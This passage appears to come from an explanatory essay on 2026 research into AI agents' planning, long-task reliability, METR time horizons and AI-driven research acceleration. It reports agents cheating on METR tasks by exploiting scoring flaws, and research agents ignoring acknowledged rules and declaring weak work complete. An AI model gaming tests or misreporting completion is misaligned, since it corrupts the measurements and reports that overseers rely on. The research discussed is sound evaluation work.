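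Everyday plans often have to satisfy a limit that no single step can break, such as a total budget. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can make such plans for trips and shopping. In the travel tasks, an agent looks up trains, hotels, opening hours and prices in a closed database, then writes an itinerary for several days with times to the minute and a full list of costs. In the shopping tasks, it looks for the best basket, and because of coupons, choosing a more expensive item can lower the total price. Programs score the results, after a language model converts each itinerary to a standard format.

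| Model, with reasoning on | Trips fully correct | Baskets fully correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 35.0% | 54.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22.7% | 45.0% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5 | 18.9% | 44.2% | 31.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.9% | 51.7% | 28.8% |

GPT-5.2 scored 85.8% on the trips with partial credit, but only 35.0% of its itineraries were right in every respect. Unrelated failures on individual requirements could account for most of this gap, which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that agents struggle to combine correct parts into a coherent whole. The model passed each of eight common-sense checks 88.5% of the time on average, and met all of the user's personal requirements in 83.3% of tasks. If these failures were unrelated, it would get everything right in about 31% of tasks (0.885⁸ × 0.833), slightly below its actual score.

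An analysis of 140 runs that Claude Opus 4.5 failed is better evidence. The most common failures were in the plan as a whole, such as overlapping times or a poor combination of coupons. The agent also missed conditions that the user hadn't mentioned but the database showed, such as a flight with only two seats left for a party of four. Scores fell as trips grew from two days to seven, because a small early mistake could disrupt everything after it. Reasoning before acting helped a great deal. With it switched off, the same model got only 6.7% of trips fully right.

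Planning everything in advance is harder than choosing the next step. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two across 4,209 cases from 22 domains. In one part, the model writes a complete plan before anything happens. In another, it receives a record of what has happened so far and chooses the next one to three actions. A language model grades the answers against reference solutions, so the scores are less certain than those from a program like VAL.

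| Model | Complete plan correct | Next steps correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 80.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 57.6% |

Working step by step helps GPT-4o, the oldest of these models, the most. But newer models' complete plans were still easily disrupted. When Sun and colleagues added irrelevant tools to the list, GPT-5's score for complete plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4%, while its score for next steps fell from 85.3% to 78.7%. A longer list has more wrong choices at every step, and a model that commits to the whole plan gets no feedback to correct them.

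### Recognising that a plan can't work

The benchmark includes 400 tasks that nobody could complete, so the right response to them is to refuse. The next table shows the share of these tasks that each model declined.

| Why the task is impossible | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conditions contradict each other | 80% | 65% | 72% |
| Information is missing | 40% | 43% | 19% |
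| A necessary tool is missing | 75% | 65% | 16% |
| An image is missing | 89% | 16% | 53% |

All three did fairly well when the contradiction was there to read. Missing information was harder, and the models often made something up instead. This resembles the earlier finding that models overlook unstated constraints. (A model could score well here just by refusing often, but GPT-5 also had the best record on complete plans for solvable tasks.)

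The same study offers some support for Kambhampati's view that checks should come from outside. At first, 22.0% of the complete plans from the open model InternVL3.5-241B were correct. This rose to 51.3% when the model revised its own work using a list of common errors, and to 60.0% when a separate critic used the list. Better plans also led to somewhat better results on a simulated customer-service test, where GPT-4o's average reward rose from 0.56 to 0.63 after it revised its plans in response to criticism. Gemini 3 Pro supplied that criticism, so part of the gain may come from a stronger model's help. Unlike VAL, a language model also can't guarantee that a plan is valid.

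A sound plan may become impossible partway through. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 327 shop-service tasks and 1,665 tools. It measures planning and execution together, unlike the tests that ask for a complete plan. The agent has to search for tools and find the intermediate facts that link what it knows to what the customer wants. The shortest solution to each task takes five to nine tool calls.

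Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.1% of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 63.1%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 52.2% and GPT-5.4 51.9%. Models that more often searched backwards from the desired result tended to do better, which fits means-ends analysis. However, a correlation across ten models can't show that backward search caused the success.

Liu and colleagues then disabled tools while leaving at least one route to the answer. GPT-5.4's score fell to about 30% when only one route remained, and to 11.4% when that route was the longest one. Tools that failed silently hurt performance the most. For example, a tool might report a customer's refund status as "tuna", and an agent that doesn't notice will pass the value to the next tool. Asking agents to continue after a wrong answer raised most models' scores by less than five percentage points.

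Finding tools wasn't the main difficulty. In 78% of the cases where agents in failed runs made a call that didn't help, they had already found a tool that would have helped, even with nothing disabled. They tended to use whichever tool they had found most recently. In 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 made some progress, took a wrong turn and never made progress again.

All of these planning scores predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so they are better evidence of what makes planning hard than of how well the newest models plan. At the school, the agent would face a blocked route of this kind if the supplier refused to renegotiate the contract. It would have to return to the options it had set aside, including the new lighting. But with the minimum purchase still in force, using even fewer units would save nothing more, so the agent would have to look for savings in the peak charges or the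 tariff.

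## Carrying out a long plan

Even with a good plan, an agent has to get a long series of steps right. Suppose the school's agent needs 100 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time. If its mistakes are independent and a single one ruins the result, its chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a 90% chance, it would need to get each step right 99.9% of the time.

This arithmetic leaves out recovery from mistakes. A caretaker who sets a heating timer wrongly will hear about the cold classroom the next morning and reset it. If the agent caught and repaired nine in ten of its mistakes, only one step in 1,000 would do lasting damage, and its chance of success would rise from 37% to 90%. But some mistakes, such as signing the wrong supply contract, can't be repaired.

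### How METR measures a time horizon

Real tasks rarely come with a count of their steps. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, therefore measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs for it. Its method, which Kwa and colleagues introduced in 2025, has four stages:

1. METR collects tasks that a program can score, mostly in software, cyber security and machine learning. The first set had 170 tasks. The larger set in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 228.
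2. Skilled people do the tasks while METR records their times. For some tasks it has only an estimate.
3. The model attempts the tasks as an agent, usually several times each.
4. METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which the same curve passes 80%. Horizons are measured in human working time, so an agent with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task much sooner or later than a person would.

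| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first three values come from METR's January 2026 release, which predates a March correction that lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. Anthropic gives the figure for Opus 4.6 in *When AI builds itself* (2026). The last value is only a lower bound, because METR's tasks are too short to measure such a model well. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR publishes new results on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it treats any value above 16 hours as unreliable.

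Cheating makes the newest values even harder to interpret. An agent may pass a test by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program without doing the work. Suppose an agent attempts an eight-hour task ten times, passing honestly in four runs, passing by cheating in three and failing in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 57% if METR leaves those runs out. Eight hours would exceed the agent's 50% horizon only under the first method. In June 2026, METR's values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on this choice, and METR did not consider them robust.

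### A constant chance of failure

If an agent can do a five-hour task, it's not obvious why it should struggle with a ten-hour one, which may be little more than two five-hour tasks in a row. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far, the *hazard*. With a constant hazard, success falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

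chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work then has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model also implies that the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322, times the 50% horizon, and that the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of under nine minutes.

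| Model, on METR's first set of tasks | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

Ord considered the first result close enough, given the noise in the data. The second is off by a factor of more than three. Compared with the prediction, Opus 4.5 fails more often on short tasks and less often on very long ones.

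One explanation is that the hazard falls during a task, perhaps because an agent that survives the confusing first steps has understood what to do. Ord adopted this view in February 2026, after Fergus Hamilton and others fitted more flexible curves to METR's data. But the same pattern appears if tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its hazard is constant on each task, but over the whole set its 50% horizon is about 3 hours and its 80% horizon is about 40 minutes. A single constant hazard with the same 50% horizon would give an 80% horizon of 58 minutes. The hard half accounts for most of the failures on short tasks but very few of the successes on long ones.

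Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. Zhao (2026) proves a general version in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. If the 80% horizon on METR's curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of constant hazards could have produced the curve. For Opus 4.5, the ratio is below a tenth. The mismatch therefore rules out a single hazard shared by all tasks, but it can't show that the hazard declines during a task.

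Zhao learns more from repeated attempts at the same task. With a constant hazard, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. This also holds for a mixture of easy and hard tasks, provided the mixture is the same at both lengths. If the hazard fell as the work went on, failure would be less likely in the second hour of the long task than in the first, so one long success would be more likely than two short ones. If the hazard rose, one long success would be less likely.

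Zhao found no reliable evidence in METR's data of a falling hazard for any model. In the older release, comparing runs launched at different times suggested a rising hazard for the five leading models, including Opus 4.5. The evidence in the newer release is less clear. The same comparison suggested a rising hazard for three of the five leading models that allow it, but when Zhao compared all pairs of runs on only the tasks with measured human times, none of ten models showed a rising hazard.

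A rising hazard would be consistent with errors that build on one another, but equally with tasks whose difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time they take a person. METR's data can't distinguish the two explanations because nobody ran the same task at several lengths. The analysis is also a single-author preprint, and Zhao could not test several of its assumptions.

### Following a plan that someone else supplies

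Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, varied the length of a single task and removed the need to plan. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn it gets a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 12, "chair" is −40 and "river" is 7, the correct totals are 12, −28 and −21. Any failure must come from execution, since the model has the plan and all the knowledge it needs.

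Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even Qwen3-32B, the best of the small open models, was more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. A constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have given it an 86% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake, so its accuracy at each turn must have been lower than it seemed at the start.

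To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers. When they made every previous answer correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat lower than at turn 1, which they attribute to the length of the text. The more wrong answers they inserted, the further accuracy fell, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. A language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of mistakes may make another mistake more likely. Larger models did better with long text but not with a record of errors.

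Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when all the earlier answers were wrong. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer to the old totals. Removing the old turns from the record also helped models that don't reason first.

Reasoning increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four additions, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed more than 100. The next table gives the longest list each model added correctly at least 80% of the time.

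| Model (2025) | Additions in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. If accuracy per step is a constant p, a model has an even chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln p steps without an error, which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Models with these two accuracies would score almost the same on a short test. The addition test shows that a model can fail at a long task even when it has the exact method for doing it. The task is artificial, though, and a few lines of code would do it perfectly. The scoring also gives no credit for mistakes the model later corrects.

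### Using a skill inside a larger task

An agent may also do a step less carefully when it is part of a larger task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), using simulated blocks 5 to 10 centimetres high. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement has a random error of about 10%, so it needs several to estimate a block's height well.

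The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks it judged tallest. This gave the result the model should achieve if it used its full measuring skill, and they compared its actual towers with that:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of skills − random result)

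If random towers average 15 centimetres, the model's towers average 17, and full use of its skill would give an average of 18, the score is 2/3. A model with poor measuring skill can still score 1, because the score is relative to the model's own ability.

Every model took fewer measurements when finding the blocks' heights was only the first part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full skill. Both did very well at building a chosen arrangement despite distractions and random disturbances, so the shortfall was mostly in gathering information. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little. Text length did not explain the difference.

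Goal-directedness may be too strong a term for this. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, which would produce the same behaviour. A model can also fail because it lacks an ability that the separate tests missed, such as seeing how the parts fit together. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly warns about judging goal-directedness from behaviour. Everitt and colleagues had to leave out reasoning models because they kept making up the environment's replies. All the models they tested date from early 2025 or before.

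Testing each skill separately can overstate what an agent will do in a long job. An agent might go through all twelve months of the school's meter file when asked only to analyse it, but look at just one week before moving on to tariffs when asked to cut the bill.

### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues took the opposite approach and made every step a separate job. Their system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The reasoning models of the time, working alone and without tools, became unreliable beyond five or six discs. MAKER used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason before it answers.

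For each move, MAKER works as follows:

1. A program gives the model the positions of the discs, the previous move and a strategy for solving the puzzle. The model sees nothing else of the history.
2. The model returns one move and the positions that result from it.
3. The program discards the answer if it is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
4. It collects more answers to the same question until one has k more votes than any other. That answer becomes the starting point for the next move.

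Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same rival answer, which is the worst case. The chance that the right answer wins is

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

To see why, take any series of votes in which the right answer wins by three. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one gives a series in which the rival wins by three. At 99% accuracy, the second series is (0.01/0.99)³ times as likely as the first, or about one in 970,000. The same ratio holds for every such pair of series. For s steps, the chance of finishing without an error is

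(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

With p = 0.99 and 1,048,575 steps, the results are:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move at each step | Chance of no errors at all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Going from k = 3 to k = 4 takes only about a third more calls to the model. GPT-4.1-mini's error rate was far below one in 100, so Meyerson and colleagues could use k = 3. They ran the full puzzle once, and every move was correct.

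The formula assumes that errors are independent, and here they nearly were, though a few moves were much harder for the model than others for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding badly formatted answers helped, because they tended to come from runs in which the model had become confused. Voting also requires the right answer to be more common than the wrong one, or more votes will make the mistake more certain. Most models in the car-wash test were wrong in every run, so a vote would have confirmed their wrong answer.

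Meyerson and colleagues broke the task into steps for MAKER. The prompt contained the strategy, every step had the same form, and the positions of the discs held all the information the model needed about earlier steps. The researchers deliberately tested only execution, and they consider finding the right decomposition automatically an open problem. In early experiments, agents voted on how to split a multiplication of large numbers, and the researchers call the results promising.

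At the school, no short description of the current state would be enough. A model call given only the list of tariffs would lack the information about the choir and the minimum purchase. Voting would also be difficult, because two equally good letters to the supplier would rarely match word for word.

### Where longer tasks go wrong

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, studied agents that had no such help. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and lengthens tasks by adding necessary steps or by joining several tasks. They collected more than 3,100 runs from versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4, then sorted the failures into seven kinds, which can occur together.

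| Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | Someone renames columns in a database, and the agent keeps using the old names |
| Instruction | Asked to change all files except the user's own, the agent changes every file |
| False assumption | The agent assumes that every table records when each entry was created |
| Planning | The agent deletes a backup before it has finished moving the data |
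| Accumulated error | An early table wrongly includes deleted records, and every later analysis uses it |
| Forgetting | The user forbids changes to payment tables, and the agent later proposes one although the instruction is still in its text |
| Limited memory | The text grows too long, and the harness drops an earlier notice about who owns which files |

The last three kinds occur mainly in long tasks. Sinha and colleagues produced self-conditioning artificially, and accumulated error is its realistic form. It makes a constant hazard implausible for long tasks. Forgetting is harder to fix with more memory, because the agent still has the instruction but fails to apply it.

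As tasks were lengthened, success typically held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. A constant chance of failure at each step would cause the largest losses at the beginning, so this pattern also suggests that the chance of failure rises with length, though the added steps may have been harder. The length at which success dropped sharply varied greatly. Agents working on websites failed after much smaller extensions than agents working with databases.

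Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate long tasks, and that better models alone won't be enough. The second claim goes beyond the evidence, since they plot only two models at every length, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025. They also used a language model to classify the failures. On 40 runs, it agreed closely with one human expert (0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but two experts agreed less well with each other (0.61), so the boundaries between kinds of failure are somewhat uncertain.

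### Software projects with strong verifiers

Long projects become much easier when a program can detect mistakes soon after an agent makes them, as is often possible in software. In the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust, the existing version defined what the new one had to do. Compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions, are another good example because decades of test programs and several trusted compilers already exist.

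*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler in Rust. The agents wrote about 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions and without internet access, for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the kernel of the Linux operating system for three families of processor, and it passes about 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

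The project had no orchestrator. Each agent picked the next obvious problem, claimed it by writing a small file in a shared folder, and merged its changes with the other agents' work. This worked while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to divide up, but not once the agents reached the Linux kernel, which was in effect one huge test. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

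Carlini solved this by writing a test program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the new one. If the kernel failed, the fault had to be in that selection, and the agents could narrow it down by compiling more of the files with GCC. This let different agents work on different bugs. Carlini left the compiler's code to the agents, but he supplied the verifier and, at the hardest point, the way to divide the work, and the $20,000 price doesn't include his time.

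The compiler was impressive but unfinished. On ordinary PC processors, it relied on GCC for a small part of the code that starts Linux. The compiler's own assembler and linker, which turn its output into a runnable program, were still unreliable. It couldn't build every C program, and the code it produced ran more slowly than GCC's even with GCC's optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to get the agents to fix several of these problems but only partly succeeded, because by then new features and repairs were frequently breaking things that had worked.

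## Goals with no automatic test of success

Carlini's agents could use test programs to determine whether a change had helped, what to work on next and when a piece of work was finished. Most goals have no such tests. The school's agent has none for its energy plan, so it has to judge its own progress, recognise when an approach isn't working and decide when to stop.

An agent with a weak check on its own work will accept many bad plans. Suppose one in five of its draft plans is good, and it keeps drafting until a plan passes the check. If the check accepts 90% of good plans and 1% of bad ones, 96% of the plans it accepts will be good. If it accepts 40% of bad ones instead, only 36% will be. Drafting more plans doesn't raise that share, because each one goes through the same lenient check.

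In real work, goals can also change while people pursue them, and people may still disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Most benchmarks leave such work out because a program can't score it, so researchers who study it need human judges who know the subject.

### Shadow evaluations

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question of a recently finished paper that wasn't yet public, and had its authors grade the answer. They call this a *shadow evaluation*, because the agent works on the same question as the original team without seeing its findings. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the problem.

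The usual alternative is to submit an AI-written paper to a conference, where reviewers don't know who wrote it. But reviewers often disagree. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the accepted ones.

Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS. One, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other, from the University of Toronto, was how to detect when the tables of data given to a model have changed in character, for example if a hospital's model for adult patients started receiving children's records.

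For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had $3,000 to spend on model use, a separate allowance for graphics processors, its own computer and access to the web. It worked in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. A sub-agent reviewed each draft on the conference's review form, seeing only the finished paper, and Claude could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools. People stepped in to fix a bug in the harness, to extend the deadline from five days to six, and to ask for a more readable final draft.

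The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the Toronto paper scored 1. Yet the agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. Beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question on this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The authors also liked the agents' first hypotheses, which resembled their own early ideas.

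The agents ran into trouble after those first ideas. Kirgis and colleagues identified five failures in the logs, the most basic of which was poor judgement of what a publishable result requires. The agents tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data and took a negative result as proof that the idea was wrong. The Toronto agent tried a few signals from inside the model, then concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, a co-author, called this "a huge leap".

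The agents were also bad at backtracking. The one studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The Toronto agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours and never changed direction after that. Because the agents started with their most ambitious hypotheses and dropped them quickly, they ended up with the least interesting ones.

A third failure was that the agents did not respond creatively to criticism. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, when they needed a stronger experiment or a different framing of the question. The AI reviews contained many of the complaints that the human experts later made, including the hand-picked data, along with minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight.

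The agents also failed to use all their resources or follow all their instructions. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. One declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its reviewer had rejected it again. Both ignored rules they had acknowledged at the start, such as how long to explore. Both papers also ran over the nine-page limit onto a tenth page, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

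The AI reviewer and the experts both rejected the two papers, but this doesn't show that the AI reviewer could serve as the missing verifier. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. To find out whether the AI reviewer can recognise good research, someone would have to test it on good papers.

Two papers are too few to establish how often agents fail. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Several of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have influenced how they designed the experiment and interpreted the logs. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had found nothing. The bug in OpenClaw also reset the Toronto agent's session 14 times and the other agent's five times, erasing some context.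 Still, the scores were so low that modest grader bias probably doesn't explain them. More time or money might not have helped either, since the agents left both unused.

To check whether the harness was the problem, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the Toronto experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left to write the paper. It found a dataset with a real change in it, which was an improvement, but its experiments were still too small and it contributed nothing new. One further run isn't conclusive, but it makes OpenClaw a less likely cause. The team couldn't test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in AI research.

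An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers went much better. With a similar set-up, the older Claude Opus 4.6 built an iPhone app and released it without help. An app that doesn't start is obviously unfinished, but an agent can complete every section of a weak paper without any sign that the paper is weak.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

AI companies have far more data on this kind of work, because their researchers hand tasks to agents every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often its coding agents completed research tasks on their own.

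| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In September, people had intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Agents also rarely did high-level planning, such as choosing what to study.

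Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for *inference* (running a trained model to produce answers). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that success rates in broader categories between August and October were 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

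Agents did not consistently do better on tasks that can be checked automatically. They did badly on inference code, which engineers can test and time, and scored highest of the three categories in communication, even though no automatic test can measure whether a summary of an experiment is clear and fair. The tasks may differ in difficulty and length, and people may be readier to accept a decent summary than code that almost works. TechRadar adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a lot of time to correct.

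OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from a change in what researchers choose to delegate. The effect could be large. Suppose an agent's success rate stays at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on inference-coding tasks. If monitoring makes up a fifth of its work, its overall success rate is 36%. If monitoring grows to three fifths, the rate rises to 57% although the agent hasn't improved. Changes in delegation could also hide some progress, because researchers who trust an agent more may give it harder problems. OpenAI compares tasks of the same length, but this removes only part of the bias.

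OpenAI also asked its researchers who had supplied the main ideas behind two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), from the Argentine news site Infobae, reports their answers. For GPT-6 Astra, researchers working on *pre-training*, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights, and another said his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

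These are recollections, and it's hard to say who came up with an idea in a long conversation. But they fit the shadow evaluations, in which the agents produced reasonable first hypotheses but couldn't tell which ones deserved more work. OpenAI's researchers likewise complained that agents lack "research taste". One said he had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

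### Benchmark horizons and daily work

*The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares figures from inside the companies with METR's time horizons and argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do at work. Naam puts the 80% horizon for real research tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores are roughly six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predict.

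He attributes the gap to the fact that a benchmark can include only tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which excludes much of the messiness of real work. That is plausible, but several other things also widen the gap.

The two measures count human time differently. METR bases its task lengths on generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes METR's estimate that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, gaps of 33 and 41 times would shrink to about three and four times. Also, the long horizons are predictions. METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours, which is 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. Newer models presumably do better, but how much better is a guess based on extrapolation.

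Using an 80% threshold also makes the result sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to their length. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard and a 50% horizon of ten hours, which gives an 80% horizon of 3 hours 13 minutes. Now suppose that 15% of requests are bound to fail because they are ambiguous or a tool is broken. To reach 80% overall, the agent must succeed at 94% of the other requests, so its 80% horizon falls to less than 53 minutes. Its 50% horizon falls only to 7.7 hours. Naam raised his OpenAI figure to allow for such failures and says that other reasonable allowances wouldn't change his conclusions much, but no one knows the right allowance.

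The gap is still sizeable at a 50% success rate. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, so their 50% horizon was probably below three hours. METR puts the 50% horizon of Mythos Preview, an older model from another company, at 16 hours or more. Naam seems right that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as the length of job an employer can hand over to an agent, even if his 80% figures exaggerate the difference.

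METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and interviewed employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Their main measurement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that a combined index of benchmark scores had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

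METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the current acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stressed that this number was very uncertain. Naam replies that Anthropic gained much of its speed by catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

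Outsiders can't properly check METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted this drawback, arguing in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

METR and Naam can both be right. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR's conclusion concerns "well specified tasks", and METR warned that an index of easily verified tasks may exaggerate the real improvement. Staff also told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. A company can benefit enormously from agents that fail at most long tasks, as long as its researchers choose what to delegate and catch the failures. In a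 small poll at OpenAI, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

The work that AI doesn't speed up then limits overall progress. This is *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer design. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology essay by members of the shadow-evaluation team, applies it to research. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. But even if AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would take 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the original time, so overall progress would roughly double. People would still do all the work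 that AI couldn't speed up, which might include choosing the questions.

### Shops, charities and freelance jobs

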